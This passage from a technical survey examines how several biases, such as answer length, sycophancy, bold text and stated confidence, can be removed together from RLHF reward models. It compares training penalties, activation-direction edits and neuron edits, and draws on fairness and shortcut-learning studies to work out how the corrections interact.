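Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien (2025), in *Position*, argue for this approach whenever a requirement is non-negotiable. They trained a classifier whose average predicted probability for one class had to be at least 70%. They tried 20 fixed weights, and none brought the average within one percentage point of the target. When they used the same 20 numbers as step sizes for the Lagrangian method, 15 of them did. Accuracy was 84% with the Lagrangian method and 74% with the fixed weight that came closest to the target. A finer search might well have found a suitable weight,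 as they acknowledge.

Sometimes no penalty weight gives the best solution within a limit. One example is minimising cos x for x between 0 and π/2, subject to sin x ≤ 0.5. The solution is x ≈ 0.52. Replacing the limit with a penalty of weight c means minimising cos x + c sin x instead. If c is below 1, the minimum is at π/2, which breaks the limit. If c is above 1, the minimum is at 0, where sin x is 0, well below the limit. The Lagrangian method found the solution, but only with a damped multiplier update.

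Ramirez and colleagues accept that fixed penalties suit soft preferences, that multipliers can oscillate, and that a limit met on training data may not hold on new data. For reward models, choosing the limit is also a problem, because length is partly informative about quality. If the limit is too strict, enforcing it will overcorrect more reliably than a fixed penalty would.

### From one weight to several

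Li and colleagues tested seven weights for their length penalty: 0.1, 0.3, 0.5, 1, 2, 5 and 10. At 0.1, the reward model behaved much like one without a penalty. At 10, the correlation between reward and length was lowest, but accuracy on RewardBench, a standard set of preference pairs, dropped significantly. Accuracy peaked at 1, the weight they used in their main experiments. At that weight, the correlation on another benchmark, RM-Bench, was still 0.468, compared with 0.533 without the penalty.

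The strongest penalty, with a weight of 10, overcorrects on one benchmark but not on RM-Bench, where the model still does better when style favours the correct answer. In RM-Bench's "Hard" pairs, the wrong answer is more elaborate than the correct one, and in its "Easy" pairs the correct answer is more elaborate. Raising the weight from 1 to 10 increased accuracy on Hard pairs from 47.9% to 64.4% and reduced it on Easy pairs from 88.9% to 74.9%. The overall score rose slightly, from 69.35% to 70.18%.

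This sweep covered only the length penalty. When the researchers added a sycophancy penalty, they fixed both weights at 1. The best length weight may change once a second penalty is present. In the first worked example, the sycophancy penalty alone halved the covariance with length, so a length weight tuned without it could be larger than necessary.

Trying every combination of seven values for each of k weights requires 7ᵏ training runs, or 49 for two biases and 343 for three. One of Li and colleagues' length-debiasing runs took 67 minutes on eight GPUs. At that rate, 49 runs would take over two days and 343 would take about 16. Tuning each weight separately needs only 7k runs, but it assumes that the penalties don't interact. *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF* avoids tuning by adding its correlation penalty directly to the preference loss, which amounts to a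 fixed weight of 1.

Searching for the right strengths takes much less computation when the edits are made to a finished reward model. *BiasReducer* (Liu, Miao and colleagues, 2026) changes only the final layer, which turns activations into a score. For each bias, it chooses the edit strength that changes the scores most while keeping the loss of preference accuracy on held-out data within a fixed limit. This takes k short searches and no retraining. When biases were corrected one at a time, separate strengths raised accuracy on three bias benchmarks by an average of 6.2, 15.7 and 6.0 points, compared with 5.0, 9.7 and 4.2 for one shared strength tuned on the same data. On the first benchmark, however, an untuned strength of 1 raised accuracy more, by 7.7 points. Limiting the accuracy lost to each edit also doesn't by itself limit the loss when several edits are combined.

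### Noise from rare features

Training estimates each correlation from a small batch of answers, so the estimate is unreliable when a feature is rare. *From Lists to Emojis* (Zhang, Xiong and colleagues, 2024) penalised the correlation between reward and the number of bold words, using a two-headed model like *ODIN*'s. Fewer than 2% of the answers contained bold text. At a rate of 2%, about 8% of batches of 128 answers would contain none, leaving the correlation undefined. If just one answer in a batch has bold text, the correlation equals that answer's standardised reward divided by √127, so the penalty depends on how a single answer scored.

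To fix this, they grouped the training pairs by whether each pair contained the pattern, and skipped the penalty in batches without it. The table shows how often the bold version of an otherwise identical answer won and the accuracy on four RewardBench categories, all in percent.

| Penalty on bold text | Bold wins | Chat | Chat-Hard | Safety | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 89.0 | 98.3 | 71.4 | 83.1 | 85.1 |
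| Weight 0.1 | 56.0 | 84.2 | 63.3 | 75.8 | 81.0 |
| Weight 0.1, regrouped | 54.5 | 98.0 | 72.5 | 83.3 | 88.6 |

Without regrouping, the penalty on bold text removed most of the bias but lowered the safety score by 7 points and the chat score by 14. Regrouping the same data removed almost all of this loss, which suggests that a conflict between goals was not the main cause. A penalty of the same weight on lists, which were about 20 times as common as bold text, caused no such loss even without regrouping. Penalizing emojis would presumably cause the same problem wherever they are as rare as bold text was here.

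Noise also affects common features. Even when the true correlation is zero, the absolute correlation in a batch of 128 answers averages about 0.07. A Lagrangian method that checked a limit of 0.05 on each batch would therefore keep raising the multiplier after the bias had gone. The developer would need to average the signed correlation over many batches before comparing it with the limit.

### Correcting each head separately

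ArmoRM, the reward model with 19 heads, largely avoids conflicts between gradients. *Interpretable Preferences via Multi-Objective Reward Modeling and Mixture-of-Experts* (2024) describes freezing the main network and fitting only a final linear layer by regression. Because the activations are fixed, fitting one head doesn't disturb the others.

ArmoRM also decorrelates each head from verbosity. If the measure is Pearson correlation and the scores are standardised, this means replacing a head's score s with s − ρv, where v is the verbosity score and ρ is the correlation between the two. The data determine ρ, so there is no penalty weight to tune. Any fixed weighted sum of the corrected heads is then also uncorrelated with verbosity. But ArmoRM varies the weights from prompt to prompt, so the final score can still be correlated with verbosity if heads get more weight on the prompts where they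 favour verbose answers.

The correction also does not extend to every other bias. Zhang and colleagues tested ArmoRM on answers that differed only in formatting. The version with a list won 50.5% of the time, close to the ideal of 50%, but the version with bold text won 98% of the time.

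## What does research on fair and robust classifiers show about removing several biases?

Researchers faced the same problem with classifiers, which sort inputs into classes, before anyone debiased reward models. Fairness researchers try to stop a classifier from treating people worse because of a protected attribute such as sex or race. Robustness researchers try to stop it from using shortcuts, such as recognising a seabird by the water behind it. Not all of their results carry over to reward models, but they are relevant because a reward model acts as a classifier when it picks the winner of a preference pair, and length and sycophancy are its shortcuts.

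### Conflicting criteria for one attribute

The best-known impossibility results in fairness concern a single attribute. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, studied three fairness properties of scores such as a defendant's estimated probability of reoffending. First, the score should be calibrated in each group, so that 30% of the people in that group with a score of 30% reoffend. Second, reoffenders should have the same average score in both groups. Third, non-reoffenders should too. All three can hold only if prediction is perfect or both groups have the same share of reoffenders (the same base rate).

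The reason is short. Let p be a group's base rate, and let s₁ and s₀ be the average scores of its reoffenders and non-reoffenders. Calibration makes the group's average score equal to its base rate:

p·s₁ + (1 − p)·s₀ = p

This rearranges to s₀ = (1 − s₁) · p/(1 − p). If two groups have different p but the same s₁ and s₀, the equation holds for both only when s₁ = 1 and s₀ = 0, which is perfect prediction.

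Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, derived a similar result for yes-or-no decisions. In this invented example, a classifier flags people as high-risk:

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| People | 100 | 100 |
| Reoffenders | 50 | 20 |
| Reoffenders flagged | 40 | 16 |
| Non-reoffenders flagged | 10 | 4 |
| Share of flagged people who reoffend | 80% | 80% |
| Share of reoffenders missed | 20% | 20% |
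| Share of non-reoffenders flagged | 20% | 5% |

Flagged people are equally likely to reoffend in both groups, but a non-reoffender in group A is four times as likely to be flagged as one in group B. Flagging 12 more non-reoffenders in group B would equalise the rates in the last row, but then only half of the flagged people in that group would reoffend. Chouldechova used the result to explain a dispute over COMPAS, a risk score used in American courts. In the COMPAS data, 51% of Black defendants and 39% of white defendants reoffended, so a score with equal predictive value had to have unequal error rates.

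These theorems are about several criteria for one attribute, so they apply to each bias separately but don't show that corrections for length and sycophancy conflict. Suppose the longer answer wins 60% of training pairs. If a reward model predicts imperfectly and its win probabilities are calibrated for both longer and shorter answers, it must give longer winners a higher average probability than shorter winners. If the 60% partly reflects annotators' bias, the developer has good reason to give up calibration to the labels.

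### Unfairness to combinations

A classifier can pass a fairness test on each of two attributes and still be unfair to people with a particular combination of them. Kearns, Neel and colleagues (2017), in *Preventing Fairness Gerrymandering*, illustrate this with a classifier that accepts only Black men and white women. The four groups are the same size, and the table shows how many people the classifier accepts from each.

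| | Black | White | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Men | 100% | 0% | 50% |
| Women | 0% | 100% | 50% |
| Average | 50% | 50% | |

The same thing can happen in a reward model. Suppose it adds a point to answers that are either long and sycophantic or short and critical, and all four combinations are equally common. Long and short answers then receive the same average bonus, as do sycophantic and critical ones. This bonus is the product term φ₁φ₂ from the earlier algebra, which separate correlation penalties on length and sycophancy cannot remove.

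The problem also occurs outside constructed examples. *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, a 2026 review, reports that common debiasing methods often satisfy the constraint on each attribute but substantially violate it for combinations of attributes.

There are 2ᵈ combinations of d yes-or-no attributes. Kearns and colleagues proved that finding an unfairly treated subgroup is computationally hard in the worst case. For practical use, they designed a game in which an auditor searches for the worst violation and a learner adjusts the classifier in response. Using simple regression for both roles, they trained approximately fair classifiers on crime data with 18 protected attributes. Computation is less of a problem for reward models because a developer can test all 32 combinations of five yes-or-no features. Collecting enough examples of the rare combinations is harder.

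### Repairing one attribute at a time

In *Fairness Improvement with Multiple Protected Attributes*, Chen, Sarro and colleagues (2023) measured how often correcting for one attribute reduces fairness for another. They applied 11 methods to five datasets on income, reoffending, credit default and healthcare use, each with two protected attributes. Using four types of model and three measures of fairness, they tested each method in 120 scenarios and repeated each scenario 20 times.

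On average, correcting for one attribute reduced fairness on the other in 57.5% of scenarios, ranging from 22.5% to 88.3% depending on the method. These figures overstate the harm, because a correction with no real effect on the other attribute would still appear to reduce fairness about half the time. Reductions that were both statistically significant and large occurred in 29.1% of scenarios. A method that only reweights the training data reduced fairness in 49.2% of scenarios, and the reduction was both significant and large in 2.5%.

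One of the most harmful methods changes the classifier's uncertain decisions in favour of the disadvantaged group. The classifier is often uncertain about non-white men and white women because each group has one advantage and one disadvantage. Correcting for sex then moves favourable decisions from non-white men to white women, which widens the racial gap.

Harm was more common where the correlation between the two attributes was more negative, as the earlier algebra predicts. In the example with a = b = 1 and ρ = −0.5, a length penalty alone raises the reward's covariance with sycophancy from 0.5 to 0.75. But the evidence is thin, because the five datasets give only five correlations, all between −0.07 and 0.10. Two healthcare datasets had nearly the same correlation but different rates of harm, about 69% and 50%.

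Correcting for both attributes together reduced accuracy by 2.4% on average, compared with 2.1% for one. The F1-score, which here weights the rare and common classes equally, fell by 1.7% instead of 0.8%. Chen and colleagues warn that measuring only accuracy misses this decline. But two separate effects would also add up to about twice the loss from one, so the average shows almost no interference.

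The effect varies by method, though. Prejudice Remover, which adds a penalty to the training loss, is the closest to a debiasing penalty on a reward model. Its F1-score fell by 3.4% when it corrected for one attribute and by 10.4% when it corrected for two. With another method, performance fell less when correcting for both attributes than for one. The contrast between accuracy and F1 does not carry over directly to reward models, because preference pairs have no rare class, but the extra drop in performance from a second penalty might.

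Debiasing can have side effects in language models too. Chand, Baca and Ferrara (2025), in *No Free Lunch in Language Model Bias Mitigation?*, applied four methods to ten models, targeting bias about race, religion, gender or profession. Correcting one bias frequently worsened others or made the model less coherent. Two of the methods subtract a bias direction from the activations, as Fein and colleagues do in reward models, so their method could plausibly have similar side effects. However, the test had only 78 examples for religion, so a single model's score on that bias has a standard error of up to about 6 percentage points.

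### The Whac-A-Mole problem

Li, Evtimov and colleagues (2022), in *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma*, found that reducing an image classifier's reliance on one shortcut can make it do worse when another shortcut is misleading. They built UrbanCars, a dataset for classifying cars as urban or country types. Each picture also contains a background, such as an alley or a forest road, and an object, such as a fire hydrant or a cow. In the training data, the background and the object each match the type of car 95% of the time, independently of each other.

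The researchers trained models with labels for neither cue, one cue or both. The table gives accuracy, calculated from the reported gaps, for group DRO, a method that uses the labels to improve results for the worst-performing group.

| Cues labelled | Usual mix | Only background misleads | Only object misleads | Both mislead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither (standard training) | 97.6% | 82.3% | 86.4% | 28.4% |
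| Background | 96.0% | 91.8% | 69.1% | 39.5% |
| Object | 95.7% | 64.3% | 95.2% | 40.8% |
| Both | 91.6% | 80.7% | 88.0% | 75.2% |

Correcting for the object alone lowered accuracy from 82.3% to 64.3% on pictures where only the background is misleading. Correcting for the background alone caused a similar drop on pictures where only the object is misleading.

These are the four models needed to calculate an interaction. Where both cues mislead, the interaction is 75.2 − 39.5 − 40.8 + 28.4 = +23.3 points, so the joint correction gained far more than the two separate gains combined. On the usual mix it is −2.5 points, which is interference. This is probably because a model that loses one cue can still rely on the other, but not if it loses both. Three other methods that use labels also had negative interactions on the usual mix, of −2.3, −7.5 and −17.0 points.

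The largest loss came from a method that discards data until all groups are the same size. Balancing one cue leaves about 10% of the pictures, but balancing both leaves only 1%, because both cues mislead in 0.25% of them. A developer who balanced preference pairs by several features would face the same shortage.

Li, Evtimov and colleagues also studied ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs in which many training pictures of cartons carry a watermark. They found that models use watermarks to recognise cartons. Changing the texture of training images reduced reliance on texture, but adding a watermark then raised carton accuracy by 36 points instead of 30. ImageNet has only 50 test pictures per class, so the six-point difference amounts to three pictures and is weaker evidence than the UrbanCars results.

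Their remedy, Last Layer Ensemble, trains a separate final layer for each kind of altered image on one shared network. Another classifier estimates which alteration a new image resembles and weights the layers accordingly. On UrbanCars, accuracy was 96.7% on the usual mix of images and 90.8% when both cues were misleading.

On ImageNet, they also trained a single final layer on all the alterations together. Accuracy on images with changed texture dropped by 69.4 points with standard training, 64.0 with the texture correction alone and 66.8 with all the corrections in one layer. Combining the corrections lost about half of the benefit for texture, although the alterations may also have diluted one another. With separate layers, the drop was 61.0 points. The nearest equivalent for reward models is Bharadwaj and colleagues' method of rewriting answers, where mixing several kinds of rewritten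 pair could dilute each correction in the same way.

### Why one group can get worse

*Peel, Don't Whack* (Alavi, 2026) explains the effect with a linear classifier that adds up evidence from the object and from each shortcut. Suppose the object adds 1.5 points towards the correct class, the background adds 2, and a second item in the picture adds 1. A misleading shortcut counts against the correct class instead.

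When only the background misleads, the total is 1.5 − 2 + 1 = 0.5, and the classifier is right. If a correction removes the second item's influence, the total becomes −0.5, and the classifier is wrong. It relies on the background as much as before, but it has lost another shortcut that favored the correct answer. A worse score on one bias test therefore doesn't prove that the model now relies more on that bias.

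Removing a cue can only help in the worst case, where every cue misleads. In this example, it raises the total from −1.5 to −0.5. The UrbanCars results fit this pattern, since each single correction reduced accuracy in one group but improved it where both cues misled. The theory also implies that not every shortcut has to be removed. Removing only the background's influence leaves 1.5 − 1 = 0.5 even when the second item misleads, so the classifier is right in every group.

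This model is close to a reward model with a linear final layer, because Bradley–Terry training is logistic regression on the difference between two answers' features. But it assumes that shortcuts are independent once the label is known, which may not hold for length and sycophancy, and that the correction completely randomises a shortcut in every training example. When Alavi edited only half of the examples in simulations, 35% of the predicted losses occurred.

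An edit can be faulty because it changes the real object as well as the shortcut. Suppose the object's evidence is correct 95% of the time and each shortcut matches the label 80% of the time. By Alavi's formula, training tolerates up to 50% faulty edits if the edits cover every shortcut, 17% if they miss one and 1% if they miss two. If the result carries over to reward models, rewritten preference pairs need careful checking when they cover only some of the biases, since a rewrite meant to add length may also introduce a mistake.

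Not much else is known about how shortcuts interact. *MiMu* (2025), which reduces several shortcuts in transformers, leaves their interactions to future work. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) warns that removing known shortcuts can lead models to exploit unknown ones. Lamparth and colleagues make the same point about policies trained on corrected rewards.

### Training for the worst group

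Group distributionally robust optimisation (group DRO) minimises the highest average loss of any group instead of the average loss over all examples. *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues, 2019) defines a group by an attribute and a label. In its Waterbirds dataset, the smallest group is waterbirds on land, with 56 of the 4,795 training pictures.

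With ordinary settings, group DRO raised worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds from 60.0% to 76.9%, but worst-group accuracy on CelebA, a dataset of celebrity faces, stayed at 41.1%. Large networks can fit every training example, which brings the loss close to zero in all groups and leaves the method little to improve. Stronger regularisation prevented this, and worst-group accuracy then reached 84.6% on Waterbirds and 86.7% on CelebA, compared with 21.3% and 37.8% for standard training with the same regularisation. Average accuracy on CelebA fell from 95.8% to 93.5%.

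For a reward model, the groups could be pairs in which the winner is longer and pairs in which it is shorter. Defining the groups by more features quickly shrinks the smallest group. If five features each favour the winner in 70% of pairs, independently, then all five favour the loser in only 243 of 100,000 pairs, compared with 9,000 for two features.

Shrestha, Kafle and Kanan (2021), in *An Investigation of Critical Issues in Bias Mitigation Techniques*, tested how debiasing methods handle multiple biases. In their Biased MNIST dataset, a model must recognise a handwritten digit despite seven misleading features, such as background colour and texture. Each feature takes ten values, so by their count k labelled features define 10ᵏ groups, or 10 million for all seven. Standard training reached 42.0% accuracy, averaged equally over groups, while group DRO reached only 27.2% when given labels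 for one feature at a time. Most methods that use labels, including group DRO, got worse as the researchers labelled more features.

They also tested the methods on questions about photographs, where standard training scored 44.8%. Group DRO scored 46.9% with 2 groups, 10.8% with 115, 28.6% with 1,833 and 19.4% with 133,328. It did worse with 115 groups than with 1,833, so how the groups are defined must matter as well as their number.

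Shrestha and colleagues recommend methods that need no bias labels. The best on Biased MNIST, at 56.6%, trains a deliberately biased network and gives more weight to the examples that network gets wrong. But Li, Evtimov and colleagues found that the same method increased the accuracy lost to a misleading object from 11.2 to 18.4 points on UrbanCars. Networks learned the background first and the object later, so a biased network may reveal only one of the two biases.

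### Fairness constraints on reward models

*Fairness Aware Reward Optimization* (Choi, Subramaniam and colleagues, 2026) applies fairness methods directly to reward models. It treats ranking a preference pair as a yes-or-no classification and uses the Lagrangian method to limit differences between demographic groups. The framework covers combinations of attributes and compares each group with one reference group. For 32 groups, this takes 31 comparisons, whereas comparing every pair would take 496.

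One experiment compared three definitions of fairness on census data about employment. Limiting the gap in average predicted probability reduced it from 0.037 to 0.007, while accuracy changed from 87.7% to 88.9%, which is within the error. The gap in error rates barely moved, from 0.112 to 0.111, but fell to 0.073 when it was limited directly. The experiment compared fairness criteria rather than corrections for different attributes, so it does not measure interference between biases.

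The same constraints could be applied to features of answers, such as length. A developer could require the reward model to rank pairs correctly about as often when the preferred answer is shorter as when it is longer. The theoretical guarantee depends on the smallest group, and halving that group's sampling error takes four times as many examples from it. Constraining combinations of features would therefore run into the same shortage of examples as group DRO.

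Other definitions fit reward models less well. *Towards Large Language Models that Benefit for All* (2025) calls a reward model fair if its average reward is about the same for prompts from different social groups. But only score differences between answers to the same prompt matter, so adding a constant to the reward for every answer to one group's prompts would change the averages without changing any ranking or the best policy under the RLHF objective. *Towards Reward Fairness in RLHF* (2025) treats reward as a resource to allocate, and adds a single fairness term to the preference objective or multiplies the objective by it. With a single term, the developer doesn't have to balance separate penalties, but can't control length and sycophancy separately.

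## What happened when several reward model biases were removed together?

At least four studies have corrected several biases in one reward model. One added penalties during training, one removed directions from the activations, one edited individual neurons, and one rewrote training pairs. The corrected models mostly had less bias than the originals, with little loss of accuracy. It is harder to tell whether the corrections interfered with one another, because only one study reports results for every model needed to calculate an interaction, and it does so for accuracy but not for the biases.

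### Penalising length and sycophancy together

Li and colleagues call their method DIR. For each preference pair, the reward model produces one vector of activations for the winner and one for the loser, and DIR takes the difference between them, Δh. A small classifier, the debiasing head, reads Δh and predicts a label b, which is 1 if the winner is the longer answer and 0 if it is the shorter. For a batch of B pairs, the penalty is

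L_length = (1/B) Σᵢ [log q(bᵢ | Δhᵢ) − (1/B) Σⱼ log q(bⱼ | Δhᵢ)]

where q is the probability that the head gives to a label. The first term measures how well each prediction fits the pair's own label, and the second how well it fits the labels of the whole batch. Suppose the winner is longer in half the pairs. If the head gives the correct label a probability of 90% every time, the penalty is 1.10. If it can do no better than 50%, the penalty is zero. (The paper prints this term with a minus sign, which would reward the dependence on length, but its text makes the intention clear.)

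Training alternates between updating the head to improve its predictions and updating the reward model to lower the preference loss plus the penalty, which makes prediction harder for the head. With the usual linear final layer, the winner's lead in score depends only on Δh. A reward model that drove the true dependence to zero would therefore rank pairs correctly equally often whether the winner is shorter or longer.

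To correct two biases, Li and colleagues add a second head for sycophancy, with its own penalty, and set both penalty weights to 1. The heads have separate parameters, but both penalties change the same activations, so the penalties could interfere with each other.

The researchers trained Llama 3.1 8B on HelpSteer3, a public dataset of human preferences. The length bias was already in the data, but they introduced the sycophancy by adding "Yes, you are right." to the start of some answers. They contaminated either 40% or 80% of the data, putting the phrase on the preferred answer 70% of the time and on the rejected answer 30%. To test for sycophancy, they added the phrase to the worse answer in clean pairs, so a model that favored the phrase could choose the wrong answer.

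| Contamination | Penalties | Correlation with length | RM-Bench total | Accuracy on clean pairs | Accuracy on traps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | Neither | 0.481 | 67.25% | 84.4% | 82.6% |
| 40% | Length | 0.424 | 68.44% | not reported | not reported |
| 40% | Sycophancy | not reported | not reported | 87.4% | 88.6% |
| 40% | Both | 0.445 | 69.96% | 86.4% | 84.4% |
| 80% | Neither | 0.467 | 65.76% | 86.4% | 79.7% |
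| 80% | Length | 0.408 | 68.53% | not reported | not reported |
| 80% | Sycophancy | not reported | not reported | 87.2% | 86.2% |
| 80% | Both | 0.424 | 68.85% | 86.6% | 85.1% |

At 40% contamination, the joint model kept 63% of the reduction in length correlation that the length penalty achieved alone, but only 30% of the gain on traps. At 80% contamination, it kept 74% of the reduction in length correlation and 83% of the gain on traps.

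Accuracy on traps reflects general ability as well as resistance to flattery. The drop in accuracy from clean pairs to traps is a better measure of sycophancy, because the two differ only in the added phrase. At 40% contamination, the drop was 1.8 points for the uncorrected model and 2.0 for the joint model, so the joint model did better on traps only because it ranked pairs better in general. At 80%, where there was much more bias to remove, the drop was 6.7 points for the uncorrected model, 1.5 for the joint model and 1.0 for the sycophancy-only model.

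The trap test cannot detect overcorrection because the phrase appears only on worse answers, so a reward model that penalised it everywhere would score well. The sycophancy-only model may have penalised the phrase everywhere at 40% contamination, since its accuracy was 1.2 points higher with the phrase than without it. A second test with the phrase on the better answer would have shown whether it did.

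### How much the missing models matter

Li and colleagues did not report the sycophancy-only model's correlation with length or the length-only model's accuracy on traps, so the interaction is unknown. At 40% contamination, the interaction for trap accuracy is 84.4 − 88.6 − x + 82.6 = 78.4 − x, where x is the length-only model's accuracy. A negative value means interference, so the two objectives interfered if x was above 78.4%.

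| Measure | Contamination | Uncorrected model | Missing model | Result at which interference disappears |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation with length | 40% | 0.481 | Sycophancy only | 0.502 or higher |
| Correlation with length | 80% | 0.467 | Sycophancy only | 0.482 or higher |
| Accuracy on traps | 40% | 82.6% | Length only | 78.4% or lower |
| Accuracy on traps | 80% | 79.7% | Length only | 78.6% or lower |
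| RM-Bench total | 40% | 67.25% | Sycophancy only | 68.77% or lower |
| RM-Bench total | 80% | 65.76% | Sycophancy only | 66.08% or lower |

Without interference, the missing model would have to be worse than the uncorrected one on the two bias measures. The single corrections on UrbanCars showed that this can happen, but interference is the more natural explanation.

The joint model has the best RM-Bench total in both settings, but this does not rule out interference. At 80% contamination, it beat the length-only model by only 0.32 points. If the sycophancy penalty alone raised the total by more than that, the joint model's gain was smaller than the sum of the two separate gains. This is quite likely, since the penalty raised accuracy by 0.8 points on clean pairs and 6.5 points on traps.

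All of these differences could be partly noise, because the tables give one result per model, with no repeated seeds or error bars. In a separate experiment with the sycophancy penalty alone, accuracy on traps was 85.1% at 20% contamination, 88.6% at 40% and 86.2% at 80%. More contamination should make the task harder, so the 3.5-point rise between 20% and 40% is probably due to chance. If the 88.6% was high by chance, the joint model's large loss at 40% contamination is exaggerated, and the 1.1-point loss at 80% may be closer to the truth.

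The results suggest the "controlled trade-off" that Li and colleagues describe, since adding a second penalty weakened the effect of the first. But they trained the joint model with only one pair of weights, so they did not show that changing the weights controls the trade-off. They also did not measure gradients, so they could not rule out conflict during training. The length penalty was mild, lowering the correlation by only about 12% on its own, and stronger penalties might interfere more. Their formatting experiment brought the win rates of both bold text and lists close to 50%, but it also lacked models with only one of the two corrections.

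### Removing several directions at once

Fein and colleagues edit a finished reward model, so their corrections cannot interfere with each other during training. They find the other bias directions the same way as the length direction. For uncertainty, they compare answers that begin "I'm not entirely sure, but I think the answer is" with answers that begin "The answer is". For position, they use a separate direction for each of the options A to D, and for confidence, one for each of the labels "low", "medium" and "high" at the end of an answer.

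Two directions p₁ and p₂ generally overlap, and removing them one after the other would then undo part of the first removal. Suppose their overlap p₁ · p₂ is 0.5. After the removal of p₁, an activation vector has no component along p₁ but may still have a component of 1 along p₂. Subtracting p₂ leaves a component of −0.5 along p₁. The researchers avoid this by first replacing p₂ with

p₂ − (p₁ · p₂)p₁

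and rescaling it to length 1. This is the Gram–Schmidt method. If every direction is removed with the same strength α, the result doesn't depend on which comes first.

The edits mostly worked when applied one at a time. With the length direction removed, the Allen Institute for AI's reward model ranked padded correct answers above wrong ones 75.5% of the time, up from 56.2%. Removing the uncertainty direction cut the average accuracy loss from hedging from 22.6 points to about zero.

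The researchers then measured accuracy on RewardBench 2, a harder successor to RewardBench. The table gives each reward model's original accuracy in percent, followed by the change in percentage points after each edit. The last column shows the change from removing length, position, uncertainty and confidence together.

| Reward model | Baseline | Length | Position | Uncertainty | Confidence | All four |
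|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 26.4 | −2.2 | −2.1 | −2.2 | −2.3 | −0.8 |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 69.8 | −0.8 | +0.1 | +0.1 | +0.1 | −1.7 |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 85.4 | 0.0 | −0.1 | +0.6 | +0.1 | 0.0 |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 79.8 | −1.9 | −0.7 | −0.2 | −0.6 | −1.9 |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 89.4 | +0.1 | 0.0 | −0.1 | 0.0 | −0.5 |

The study reports a mean accuracy of 70.1% both at baseline and after removing uncertainty bias, and 69.3% after removing length bias, position bias or the combination. These figures differ slightly from the averages calculated from the table, but in both cases removing the combination lowers accuracy by about one point. All the edited models passed a statistical test that allowed a loss of up to five points.

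With four corrections, the interaction is the change in accuracy from applying them together minus the sum of the changes from applying each alone. For the AllenAI model, the separate corrections lowered accuracy by a total of 3.4 points but the combination lowered it by only 1.9, so the interaction is +1.5. For the smallest Qwen model, the separate corrections lowered accuracy by a total of 0.5 points and the combination lowered it by 1.7, so the interaction is −1.2. The average interaction across the four newer models is −0.2 points. DeBERTa scores close to the 25% expected from guessing, so its results are of little use for measuring lost accuracy. On a benchmark of roughly 2,000 prompts, a single accuracy score of 80% has a standard error of about 0.9 points, so these interactions are too small to distinguish from zero.

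This is good evidence that removing a few directions together does not greatly reduce accuracy. The edit removes at most nine directions from activations with a thousand or more dimensions, so a small drop in accuracy is not surprising. But the researchers did not report how much length, position or uncertainty bias remained after the combined edit, so one correction may have weakened another without changing RewardBench 2 accuracy.

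The combined edit also shrank the average gap between the scores of good and bad answers. In a version of the edit without the confidence directions, Skywork-Qwen-8B's gap fell from 10.68 to 5.52. Removing position alone reduced it to 6.94, uncertainty to 7.64 and length to 10.07. Smaller gaps count for less against the KL penalty, so a policy trained on the edited scores would stay closer to the original model unless the developer rescaled the scores.

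### Confidence needs a different strength in each model

The confidence directions illustrate why one strength may not suit every correction. Fein and colleagues added "confidence: low", "confidence: medium" or "confidence: high" to correct answers and recorded which version each reward model scored highest. A well-calibrated reward model should score the high-confidence version highest on questions it can answer and the low-confidence version highest on the others. They measured calibration as the rank correlation between the top-scoring confidence level and whether the reward model had picked the correct answer.

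| Reward model | Baseline | α = 0.5 | α = 1 | α = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 0.182 | 0.328 | 0.386 | 0.008 |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 0.068 | 0.069 | 0.146 | 0.000 |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 0.271 | 0.332 | 0.102 | 0.055 |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 0.350 | 0.353 | 0.129 | −0.005 |
| DeBERTa | 0.001 | 0.008 | 0.035 | 0.037 |

Full removal, at α = 1, more than doubled the correlation for both Qwen models but cut it by more than half for both Llama models, which were already better calibrated. The Llama models' preference for confident answers apparently carried information about their knowledge, so removing it completely was an overcorrection. At α = 1.5, the edit left half the component with the opposite sign and destroyed nearly all the calibration in the four newer models.

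RewardBench 2 does not detect this loss. Skywork-Llama-8B scored 89.4% before and after its confidence directions were removed, presumably at full strength, the study's default. A developer who removed several biases at α = 1 and checked only overall accuracy could damage calibration without noticing.

### Why sycophancy resisted removal

Fein and colleagues left sycophancy out of the combined edit because they could not remove it cleanly even on its own. They built a direction from answers that agreed or disagreed with a user's suggestion, then measured harmful and helpful agreement. Agreement is harmful when the reward model follows a wrong suggestion on a question it would otherwise get right, and helpful when it follows a correct suggestion on a question it would otherwise get wrong.

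Removing the direction reduced harmful agreement from 44% to 38% but also reduced helpful agreement from 51% to 27%, averaged over five reward models and four sets of questions. The worst case was the AllenAI model on school maths problems, where harmful agreement rose from 75.6% to 88.7% and helpful agreement fell from 96.3% to 27.6%.

The researchers also trained a linear classifier to tell the two kinds of agreement apart from the activations. Its AUC, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect separation, was between 0.49 and 0.77, depending on the reward model. The same kind of classifier separated verbose from concise answers with an AUC above 0.99 in the four newer models. The activations seem to represent agreement with little linear information about whether the user is right, so a linear edit removes agreement with correct users along with agreement with mistaken ones.

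This difficulty did not arise with DIR's sycophancy penalty because it targeted a fixed phrase, which is easy to detect and whose influence can be removed without knowing whether the user is right. The interaction that Li and colleagues observed between length and that phrase may therefore not hold for length and real sycophancy.

### Editing neurons for five biases

*Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* introduces a method called CIRM, which corrects five style biases together. The features are length, paragraph breaks, exclamation marks, bold text and overlap, the share of an answer's words that also appear in the prompt. CIRM works as follows:

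1. Run the reward model on 500 examples and record every neuron's activation at the end of each answer.
2. For each feature, select the k neurons whose activations have the highest rank correlation with it and the k with the lowest.
3. When scoring new answers, replace the activations of these neurons with their median values from the 500 examples.

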